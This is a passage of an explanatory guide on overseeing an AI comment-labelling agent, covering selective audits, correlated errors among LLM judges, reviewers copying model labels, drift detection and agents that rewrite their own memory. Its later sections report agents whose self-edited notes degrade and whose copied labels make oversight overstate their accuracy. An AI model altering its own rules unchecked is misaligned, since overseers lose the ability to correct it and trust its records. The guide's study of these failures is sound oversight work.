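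The team needs those rates when it combines audited and escalated comments. Suppose reviewers find that 300 of the agent's labels for the 1,000 escalated comments were wrong. Adding the audit's results gives 309 errors in 1,180 checks, an apparent error rate of 26%. This figure is far too high because most of the checked comments were difficult for the agent.

The correction is to weight each checked comment by the inverse of its probability of selection. Every escalated comment was certain to be checked, so it counts once. An accepted comment had a 2% chance of being checked, so it counts as 1/0.02 = 50 comments. The estimated number of errors is 300 × 1 + 9 × 50 = 750 out of 10,000, or 7.5%. If the reviewers corrected all 300 errors in the escalated comments, about 450 remain in the finished dataset, an error rate of 4.5%.

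*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions for precise estimates from data like this. Every kind of item must have a real chance of being selected for a check, and selection must not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records. Ordinary escalation fails the first condition because accepted comments are never checked, and weighting the checked comments cannot correct for that. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers this first condition rarely reasonable for selective labels, since the decisions people find easiest may never produce a label. A model can then only extrapolate from the cases it has seen, possibly wrongly.

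A moderator who picks interesting comments to check violates the second condition. They may notice a hostile username that the system doesn't record, and the team can't calculate how likely they were to pick a given comment. Using a random number generator to select comments at a recorded rate satisfies both conditions.

If the forum has only old records and no audits, differences between moderators may help, because one moderator may have checked comments that another would have accepted. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to estimate how well a classifier would do on the whole population. Such differences provide little information about comments that every moderator would have accepted.

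When the selection rate is low, weighting makes the estimate sensitive to each error found. At 2%, each additional error found in the audit raises the estimate by 50 errors. At 0.1%, the team would check only nine accepted comments, and a single error would raise the estimate by 1,000.

### Guidelines that learn only from hard cases

Selective feedback also distorts the guidelines. Suppose 240 of the 300 errors in the escalated comments involve veiled threats. A team that looks only at the escalated comments will spend its time on veiled threats. In the audit, however, six of the nine errors involve wishes for harm, which the agent labelled confidently. Each audited error represents 50 comments, so the forum has about 300 such errors, more than the 240 found for veiled threats. With only six errors to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to 650, but the estimate justifies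 a closer look at wishes for harm.

A rule learned from escalated comments can also be wrong for the rest. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the word "lesson". The agent escalates 50 of them, and 30 turn out to be threats. The other 950 are about piano, driving and chess, and the agent correctly accepts them as harmless. A model that reads only the 50 escalated comments would find that 60% of comments with the word "lesson" are threats, when the real figure is 3%. If it writes a rule about the word, the agent may start hiding harmless comments about piano lessons.

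Testing the new rule on more escalated comments won't reveal the errors it introduces among accepted ones. A revision that corrects 20 of the 1,000 escalated labels will look like an improvement, even if it also breaks 1% of the 9,000 accepted labels, which adds about 90 errors. The team should therefore include audited comments, with their weights, both when choosing which errors to work on and when testing the revision. It should also keep some easy, correctly labelled comments among the examples in the prompt, because an agent that sees only borderline cases may start to treat ordinary comments as borderline.

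## When agent and reviewer make the same mistake

Audits and learned thresholds both compare the agent's label with a reviewer's, so they miss any mistake the agent and reviewer share. If the agent labels "I hope his brakes fail on the way home" as "not a threat" and the reviewer wrongly agrees, the forum records the label as correct. Shared errors arise mainly because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same items, and because a reviewer who sees the agent's label before deciding may adopt it.

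### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice exam questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

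Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

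where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

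Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent mistakes, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But the model panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets, so people also share errors, but less than models do.

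Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of the 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 80 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 6 items. With a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on about 48. Keeping only the items they agree on therefore lowers the error rate from 8% to about 5%, whereas with independent errors it would fall below 1%.

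Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models such as Jev, which write no text. The LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The cause could be shared training or unwritten scoring conventions, and the study can't separate the two.

### What ten passes are worth

Suppose one of the agent's labels has a 70% chance of being right, and the forum asks several judges to pass or fail it. Each judge passes a right label 90% of the time. There is a 50% chance that the judges share a bias, such as treating violent wishes as jokes. Each judge passes a wrong label 90% of the time if they share the bias and 20% of the time if they don't.

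On average, a judge passes a wrong label 55% of the time. A team that treats the judges as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, each time a judge passes it. The odds start at 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and reach about 321 after ten passes, a probability of 0.997.

This calculation is wrong because the bias affects either all ten judges or none of them. Out of 1,000 such labels:

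- 700 are right, and 35% of these (0.9¹⁰) get ten passes, or about 244.
- 150 are wrong and the bias is present. Again 35% get ten passes, or about 52.
- 150 are wrong and the bias is absent. Almost none get ten passes, because 0.2¹⁰ is about one in ten million.

About 296 labels get ten passes and 244 of them are right, so the probability is 0.82.

| Passes in a row | Probability right, judges treated as independent | Probability right, allowing for shared bias |
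|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.911 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.824 |

The first few passes nearly rule out a label that is wrong for some reason other than the bias. The remaining possibilities are that the label is right or that the bias made it wrong. Both produce passes at the same rate, so more passes can't separate them. With the earlier costs, the forum accepts a label when its probability of being right is above 0.85. It accepts this label after two passes if it treats the judges as independent, but if it allows for the bias, no number of passes is enough and it needs a different kind of check.

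### How JABER chooses the next check

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, present a method that chooses checks one at a time while allowing for shared bias. It starts with an existing label and has five possible actions:

- **Accept:** keep the current label and stop.
- **Inspect:** ask a person or model whether the current label is right. The label stays the same, whatever the answer.
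- **Relabel:** get a new label, and switch to it if it differs from the current one.
- **Arbitrate:** pay for a final decision and stop.
- **Leave unresolved:** stop without a label and take a fixed penalty.

With one possible bias, JABER's joint belief consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of a right or wrong label with the bias present or absent. After each inspection or relabelling, Bayes' theorem updates all four. The chance that a check supports the current label is

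σ(*w* + *d*) if the label is right, and σ(−*w* + *d*) if it is wrong

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Each kind of check has its own *w*, which measures how well the check tells right labels from wrong ones, and its own *d*, which measures how far the bias pushes the judge towards the current label. Without the bias, *d* is 0.

If *d* is greater than *w*, judges pass a wrong label more than half the time when the bias is present. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that ignores the bias will then assign the wrong label a probability of being right that approaches 1. If *d* is 2*w*, a wrong label with the bias gets −*w* + 2*w* = *w*, the same as a right label without it, so no number of inspections can distinguish the two.

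The bias in this formula also makes judges pass right labels more often, which the ten-pass example left out. If an unbiased judge passes a right label 90% of the time and *d* is 2*w*, a biased judge passes it more than 99% of the time. A 90% pass rate over a long run of inspections therefore leaves two explanations. Either the label is right and the judges are unbiased, which had a prior probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or the label is wrong and the judges are biased, which had a prior probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability that the label is right is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, the same as before the inspections.

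Relabelling can distinguish between these explanations if the bias, relative to the check's own accuracy, is weaker or stronger during relabelling. For example, a reviewer who tends to approve any label on the screen might do much better when choosing one from scratch.

JABER needs all four probabilities because the best check depends on how often bias and error occur together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the label is right and a 50% chance that the bias is present. If the bias almost always accompanies a wrong label, inspection can't help, so JABER relabels. If it almost always accompanies a right label, inspection works well, so JABER inspects. A method that stores only the two 50% figures can't distinguish these cases.

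To choose an action, the program lists the possible results of each check and works backward from the last permitted step, much as KL-PBD does with its queue. It picks the action with the lowest expected total of checking costs and penalties, then plans again once it has the result.

### What JABER saved

In simulations of 25 settings with one bias, JABER reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65% (range 0.6% to 13.2%) compared with a method that keeps the probabilities of error and bias separate. In these settings, a wrong label counted 80 times as much as an inspection in the loss. In another simulation, JABER's loss was 10.05% lower than with a method that plans only one check ahead. That advantage fell to 3.40% when a wrong label counted 20 times as much as an inspection instead of 80.

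These simulations favour JABER because the researchers generated the judges' answers from JABER's own formula, using parameters that the program already had. JABER still outperformed the first method when they used two other formulas instead.

A lower loss doesn't always mean fewer errors. In one setting, the penalty for a wrong label was 20 and the starting label had a 70% chance of being right. JABER had a loss of 6.00 and accepted a wrong label 30% of the time, the same results as accepting every starting label unchecked (0.3 × 20 = 6). The method with separate probabilities had a slightly higher loss, 6.25, but accepted wrong labels only 18% of the time. A team that cares mainly about accuracy has to set the error penalty high enough to reflect that.

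The test with real models used 40 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, eight of which started with the wrong label. The models that inspected and relabelled each claim both read the same background account, which could be misleading. The arbitrating model didn't see the account and searched for its own evidence.

One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the starting label, "Refuted", was right. The background account gave the date as 22 September, and both the inspection and the relabelling supported the wrong answer. JABER switched to the wrong label and gave it a 0.756 probability of being right. That was too low to accept, so JABER requested arbitration, which restored "Refuted".

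JABER, the method with separate probabilities and the one-step planner all made no errors on the 40 claims, and the method that ignored bias made only one. JABER's cost was 2.67% lower than that of the method with separate probabilities and 16.99% lower than that of the one-step planner. However, a plan with the order of checks fixed in advance took the same actions as JABER on every claim. When Yang and colleagues reduced the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's cost was 19% higher than that of the method with separate probabilities. The FEVER test shows that JABER can work with real models but is too small to show a reliable advantage.

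LLMBar, a set of paired answers with known human preferences, provides stronger evidence of the underlying problem. On its adversarial questions, follow-up judgments supported wrong labels almost as often as right ones (68.5% vs. 68.8%). Further inspections were not worthwhile on these questions.

JABER handles only two possible labels and assumes that any bias stays the same throughout the checks on an item. It also needs to know how accurate each check is, and how strong and how common each bias is. Poor estimates of these can lead it to choose badly. In a test on health questions, relabelling was right 80% of the time, but the estimate from the calibration data was 72.7%, so JABER left every question unresolved. Relabelling every question would have cost less, as long as a new label wasn't too expensive.

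Estimating all these numbers would probably be more work for the forum than the planning saves. The forum can still apply the main idea, which is to switch to a different kind of check when a second similar one would add little.

### What happens when people see the model's label

People can repeat a model's errors by copying its labels. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York, with 20 possible labels and five workers per excerpt. A control group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

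A label counted if at least three of the five workers chose it. Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, even though they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

Workers took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted workers were also more confident in their answers.

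The copied labels changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest internal motive for vaccination, with four cases. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, it had 19 cases and tied for second most common.

The copying also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. This shows that a model's score is unreliable when the people who made the gold labels saw its answers first. The experiment had no expert labels, so it can't show whether the suggestions made the final labels worse.

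False attributions can sway model reviewers too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), LLM judges compared two summaries written by the same model, but one was attributed to an LLM and the other to an older method. With the basic prompt, the false attribution shifted 29% to 51% of verdicts towards the option it favoured, depending on the model. So a team that uses a second model as a reviewer should hide the source of the label from it as well.

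### When suggestions help

Some evidence favours model assistance. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), 46 professional annotators at Meta's contractors classified social media comments. Half of them saw a model's confidence scores, with its preferred answers already selected. Across 1,187 jobs, the assisted group was 12% faster than the other group and 96.5% accurate, compared with 96.3%.

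Results were worse when annotators had to write answers to questions about images. They took 23% longer with a model's draft, and some copied details that the model had made up. Auditors who didn't know which answers were written with a draft rated the assisted ones slightly more helpful on average. But on questions about whole scenes, they judged the unassisted answer more honest in 47% of comparisons and the assisted one more honest in 13%.

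Models can also find labels that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text with attributes of the speaker, rechecked items on which people and a model had disagreed. The labels people had applied were usually right, but for most attributes they had often missed about half of the labels that applied. The model had found some of these. People would probably miss a smaller share in a random sample, since these were disputed items.

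*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that 26% of 100 rechecked human annotations were wrong even though they had passed a quality check. It suggests that model assistance could reduce such mistakes, but it didn't test whether people using that assistance would accept the model's own mistakes.

The MILO classifier was trained on human labels for the same task, whereas GPT-4 had only a prompt and a more subjective set of labels. Copying suggestions improves accuracy when they are right more often than the person would have been, but it can do harm even when accuracy stays the same.

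Suppose the agent and a reviewer each mislabel 100 of 1,000 comments, and their errors are independent. A reviewer who can't see the agent's labels catches 90 of its errors and wrongly rejects 90 of its correct labels. If the reviewer sees the agent's labels and accepts half of those they would otherwise have rejected, both numbers fall to 45.

| | Reviewer works blind | Reviewer sees the agent's label |
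|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 90 |
| Errors on which both agree | 10 | 55 |

The reviewer is 90% accurate in both cases, but if a perfect adjudicator settles every disagreement, blind review leaves 10 errors and assisted review leaves 55. A study that measures only the reviewer's accuracy, as MILO did for comments, would miss this difference. Assisted review would save the forum 90 adjudications but add 45 wrong labels, which is a bad trade at the forum's usual cost of 10 per error.

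### How a copied label returns as confirmation

Suppose that, on comments that wish harm on someone, the agent is right only 70% of the time and a blind reviewer about 95%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the comments, and this low agreement correctly indicates that the agent needs help. Now suppose the reviewer sees the agent's label first and adopts it in 70% of the cases where they would have disagreed, which is close to what the crowdworkers did. Agreement rises to 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.70, or about 90%.

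The agent now looks 90% accurate on these comments, which is above the forum's threshold of 85%. An algorithm such as KL-PBD will eventually stop escalating them, and more reviews of the same kind will increase its confidence in the wrong figure. The agent may also store the copied labels as human-approved cases and use them as precedents. Nobody writes a rule about wishing harm, because the records show few errors. Retraining on these labels would also build the mistake into the model's weights.

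The agent and reviewer can make the same mistake even if the reviewer makes an honest effort every time. The records have to show which labels the reviewer chose before seeing the agent's answer, because only those are independent evidence about the agent.

### Keeping judgments independent

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers choose a label before they see the agent's, as *WhoSaidIt* did with its annotators. Reviewers can still correct an oversight after seeing the agent's label. If the forum stores both the first and the final answer, it can use the first to measure the agent's accuracy and the final one in its dataset.

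Blind review loses any time that starting from a suggestion would save, and it produces more disagreements to settle. The forum could require it for the reference set and audit samples, where an independent answer matters most, and allow suggestions for some routine work. The forum should also mix audited comments with escalated ones in the review queue. Otherwise, reviewers will know that the agent was unsure about every comment they see.

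Checking a model's labels is convenient, but agreement measured this way may overstate how often the model is right. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. The project then tried blind labelling, but went back to showing the model's labels for another 160 texts.

In *Double Triangle Annotation*, people see two conflicting answers instead of a single suggestion to accept, which should reduce copying. But when both models make the same error, no person sees it, so the forum would still need blind audits of the items on which the models agree.

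Another remedy is to choose reviewers or models with different sources of error. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. Independent errors make agreement more informative, but weak judges can outvote better ones. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel won 71.3% to 68.0%.

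A team therefore has to test its own panel on items with trusted labels, and Hossain and colleagues' methods need about 100 such items. Measuring how often the judges agree isn't a substitute. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges was often wrong together. The correlation between votes fell and the panel appeared more independent, even though its majority decisions were less accurate.

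People who work from the same guidelines and the same fragment of text can make the same mistakes too. If the forum shows every reviewer a comment without its thread, adding reviewers won't reveal that "I'm going to murder you" was about a card game. Giving one reviewer the whole thread takes more reading time but provides new evidence. JABER's arbitrator likewise had to look beyond the misleading account.

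Finally, the forum can plant test items with known answers among the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues did this with a few excerpts that nearly everyone had labeled the same way in an earlier trial. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. This showed that the workers were paying attention, but the excerpts were too easy for the checks to measure how strongly suggestions influenced harder decisions.

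A better test is to deliberately show reviewers some comments with a plausible but wrong label from the agent, and compare how often they correct it with how often they label similar comments correctly without seeing a label. With 50 such comments, a correction rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect heavy copying but not a slight tendency to copy. The forum has to pay experts to establish the right answers, replace the comments once reviewers recognise them, and keep the wrong labels out of its data. It should also tell reviewers in advance that some suggestions will be deliberately wrong, which may make them more careful.

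## Detecting drift and stopping errors from feeding back

An agent that is accurate in January may be much less accurate by June, even if the forum's team hasn't changed it. Drift is a change over time in the data, the guidelines, the reviewers' standards or the agent that alters what labels mean or how accurate they are. These changes can look the same at first, because reviewers start overturning more labels, but each needs a different fix.

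### Five sources of drift

- **New kinds of data.** The forum opens a section for livestreams, whose users write "unalive" when they mean "kill", and the agent doesn't recognise the threats.
- **Revised guidelines.** The team decides that wishing serious harm on someone counts as a threat. Older labels still follow the old rule.
- **Changing reviewer standards.** After months of reading abuse, reviewers pass comments that they would have marked in January, although the guidelines are the same.
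- **A replaced model.** The company that hosts the model swaps in a new version, perhaps without notice.
- **Retraining on the agent's own labels.** The team trains a new version on last year's labels, most of which came from the agent, and the new version learns the old mistakes.

To help separate them, the team can rerun the agent on the reference set, ask reviewers to relabel old comments without seeing their earlier labels, and audit a fresh random sample of accepted labels.

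| What changed | Agent's labels on the reference set | Reviewers' new labels for old comments | Error rate in fresh audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Same | Same | Rises |
| The guidelines | Change, but change back under the old text | Change where the rule changed | Rises if the agent misapplies the new rule |
| Reviewers' standards | Same | Change under the same guidelines | Seems to rise |
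| The model | Change under the same guidelines | Same | Rises or falls |
| The training labels | Change under the same guidelines | Same | Rises mainly where the agent was already weak |

The team can usually tell the last two rows apart by checking a log of model versions. If it changed the model and the training labels together, it can train a comparison version without the agent's labels and see whether the errors disappear.

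Some changes in the agent's labels are noise. Camuffo and colleagues distinguish variation between models, between prompts, and between repeated runs of the same model and prompt. If two such repeated runs disagree on 2% of the reference set, a 2% change next month is not evidence of drift.

A revised guideline can also fail to change labels it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria that a model used to judge answers to health questions, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the result is still a good reason to check that a new rule changes labels.

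### Reviewers whose standards move

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of changing standards, which they called "criteria drift", in *Who Validates the Validators?* Nine people who build products with LLMs used a tool to write automatic tests for a model's output, in most cases names extracted from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and for five participants, grading changed their criteria. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted grading outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

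The participants in this small study were new to the task, so some of the change may be ordinary learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people adapted their criteria after reading outputs, and asks whether such changes are real drift or reactions to the particular examples.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) later tested this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* by having 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers first rated it alongside six AI-generated ideas, then again in a second set of seven. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were much less stable. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency, and one person's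 score had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise.

Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned an LLM to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. But the score of the idea that each person rated in both rounds rose by more than that. After correcting for each person's change on the repeated idea, the improvement was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that the gains from tuning were transient. I think the data are too noisy to support that, since one repeated idea per person is a weak correction and the interval still allows a real gain. The data do show that without a repeated idea, nobody could have told whether the system had improved or the raters had become more generous.

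This means fixed gold labels can go out of date. Suppose the agent gets 475 of 500 reference comments right by January's labels, or 95%. By June, reviewers count wishes for harm as threats. The agent had labeled 20 such comments as non-threats, which was correct in January but is now wrong, so its accuracy drops to 91% even though it hasn't changed a single label. If the team keeps January's labels, the agent will still score 95% while reviewers regularly overturn its decisions.

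Blind repeats show whether the standard has changed or the reviewers are inconsistent. If reviewers relabel 100 old comments and change 12 labels, six in each direction, they are inconsistent. If 11 of the 12 go from "not a threat" to "threat", the standard has probably changed, because a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The owner of the guidelines then decides whether the new standard is better. If it is, the team writes it down and updates the gold labels. Otherwise, the reviewers need retraining.

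### A fixed set and a fresh sample

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a similar problem. Companies often use one model, the judge, to score the answers that another system gives to customers. When the scores fall, either the system has got worse or the judge has changed. On the forum, a jump in the share of comments labelled "threat" could likewise mean that users have become angrier or that the agent has changed.

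Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-scored items and have the current judge rescore one of them for every five new items. New items can't affect the fixed ones, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves, the judge must have changed. With 200 fixed items, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Detection typically took about 500 new items, or about 100 rescored ones. With 50 fixed items, rescored a quarter as often, the method detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

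The two models' average scores differed by at most about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the models gave the same helpfulness score to only 64% of the answers. Many labels can therefore change while the average stays steady. The forum can detect these changes better by running the agent on the whole reference set every week and comparing the labels one by one, which costs little for short comments.

Li also shows that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li's own test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each rescored item. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the team checks it.

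The reference set can't detect new kinds of comments because it contains none, so the forum also needs its random audits. The forum should periodically make a new edition of the set that includes audited comments, and keep the old edition for comparison. As Li acknowledges, the method also depends on the human standard staying the same, which is why the blind repeats matter.

### A control chart for the weekly audit

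A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it moves further than chance would normally take it. Suppose the forum's normal error rate is 5% and the team audits 200 accepted labels a week. The usual alarm is three standard errors above normal:

alarm = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.05 + 3 × 0.0154 = 0.096

The alarm goes off when the error rate exceeds 9.6%, which in practice means 20 or more errors out of 200. If nothing changes, it gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

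The alarm also misses real changes. If the error rate rises to 8%, the team should expect 16 errors a week, still below the alarm threshold of 20. Only about 18% of weeks will reach the threshold, so the average wait for an alarm is between five and six weeks.

A cumulative-sum chart finds the rise sooner because it remembers earlier weeks. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = old total + errors this week − 13

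Each week, the team adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts 13, which is halfway between the 10 errors expected at the normal 5% rate and the 16 expected at 8%. If the result is negative, the total goes back to 0. At the normal rate the total keeps falling back to 0, and at 8% it climbs by about 3 a week. The team sets the alarm at 9.

| Week | Errors in 200 checks | Running total |
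|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 (alarm) |

No single week here would have set off the first chart. On average, the cumulative chart detects a rise to 8% in less than four weeks and a rise to 7% in about seven, compared with 14 for the first chart. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 500 weeks. But it is slower to detect sudden failures, because a single week with 20 errors only raises the total from 0 to 7. The forum should therefore run both charts.

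Cumulative methods aren't always so sensitive. Li tested the related Page–Hinkley test on the switch between Gemini models, and it detected the change in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting method. The settings matter a great deal, so the team should try its chart on simulated drift before relying on it.

The chart also needs a precise baseline. An error rate of 5% measured on 200 comments has a margin of about 3 percentage points, which is as large as the rise the team wants to detect. Ten weeks of audits reduce the margin to about 1 point. Threats are so rare that missing them would barely change the overall error rate, so the team needs a separate chart for missed threats.

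### What a guideline revision makes stale

A confidence threshold is valid only for the agent and guidelines the team used to measure it. In the earlier example, 200 comments scored above 0.90 and four of their labels were wrong, an error rate of 2%. If a revision of the guidelines pushes another 50 comments above 0.90, and ten of those labels are wrong, the error rate rises to 14 in 250, or 5.6%, which is over the forum's limit of 5%. The team could not detect this increase from the scores alone.

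When a new rule counts wishes for harm as threats, old labels become inconsistent with new ones. If threats were 3% of comments and wishes for harm are another 1%, the share labeled as threats jumps to 4% the day the rule takes effect. A researcher who plots threats by month will see a sudden rise in hostility that never happened, and a model trained on labels from both periods will get contradictory examples.

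The team can limit the damage by treating every revision as a small release:

1. Give the guidelines a version number. Store it with every label, along with the model version, the threshold, who chose the label and whether that person saw the agent's answer first.
2. Update the gold labels that the new rule affects, and keep the old ones so that earlier scores still make sense.
3. Run the old and new versions on the reference set. Besides the usual acceptance test, check that the labels the rule was meant to change have changed.
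4. Recalibrate. Have people label a fresh random sample under the new rules and set the threshold again. Until that is finished, escalate more.
5. Relabel the affected items. Run the new version over the old comments and send a person those on which the two versions differ, perhaps 300 out of 10,000. Then check a random sample of the rest, because both versions may have missed some.
6. Keep the old version in working order, and mark every label that the new one produces, so that the team can withdraw those labels if it has to go back.

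Restoring the old guidelines may not be enough. *Layered Mutability* (2026) edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up a memory of 50 items and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour stayed almost as far from the starting point as it had been before the restoration. The memory may have preserved the change, although the paper says its way of measuring behaviour could also explain the result. Either way, the forum should restore the stored cases and thresholds together with the guidelines. If another company hosts the model, the old version may no longer exist, so the team should know in advance which model it would use instead.

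### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Drift is a greater risk when the agent revises its own instructions or memory, because no person decides when the rules change. The collapse of the self-written notes in *Agentic Context Engineering* was a single case, but evidence from 2026 suggests that slower decline is common.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without notes, and had it write down lessons from them. When it updated these notes after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to just over half after ten rounds. Accuracy stayed at 100% when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once.

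The first figure probably exaggerates the harm, since the test used only puzzles the model had just solved, some perhaps by luck. The loss was still serious in ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, where average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Newer models did better but showed the same pattern. Here the agents controlled their own memory and could revise or delete anything in it:

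| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better with its memory than without it, so memory doesn't always end up hurting performance. But a team that tested any of these agents only at its peak would have overestimated its later performance.

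Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated cases together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew lessons that were too narrow when the cases were all alike. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar theoretical process, in which repeated summaries turn a mild preference into a strong one. On the forum, the lesson "a wish for harm can be a threat if it names a person" could become "wishes for harm are threats", and a few rounds later "hostile wishes are threats".

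Rarely used rules are especially likely to be lost. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could store only a limited number of skills and deleted the least-used one when the store was full. On the forum, that would be the rule about brake failure. In another test, a model kept rewriting an agent's workflow to handle complex customer-service tasks. The agent then completed 41.8% of simple tasks, compared with 52.8% when the rewrites also had to preserve what had worked before. Both figures were measured after the rewriting, so they show that this requirement helped but not how much ability the agent had lost.

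None of these tests involved annotation, where a rule is usually shorter and easier to check than a strategy for a puzzle, but they still support an easy precaution. In several of the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, agents that kept the original cases did about as well as agents that turned them into lessons, or better. The forum should keep the original comments, labels and reasons after a rule has replaced them in the prompt. It should write new rules from those records, never from an earlier summary, and have a person approve each change.

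### Wrong labels that train the next model

Suppose the forum's training data include 100 comments wishing someone harm. The agent labelled 90 of them "not a threat", and reviewers corrected the other ten to "threat". A new model trained on these labels learns that such comments are harmless about 90% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence, which is above the forum's 85% threshold, it stops escalating them. Reviewers then correct none of the next 100, and the model trained on those labels has no evidence that such comments can be threats.

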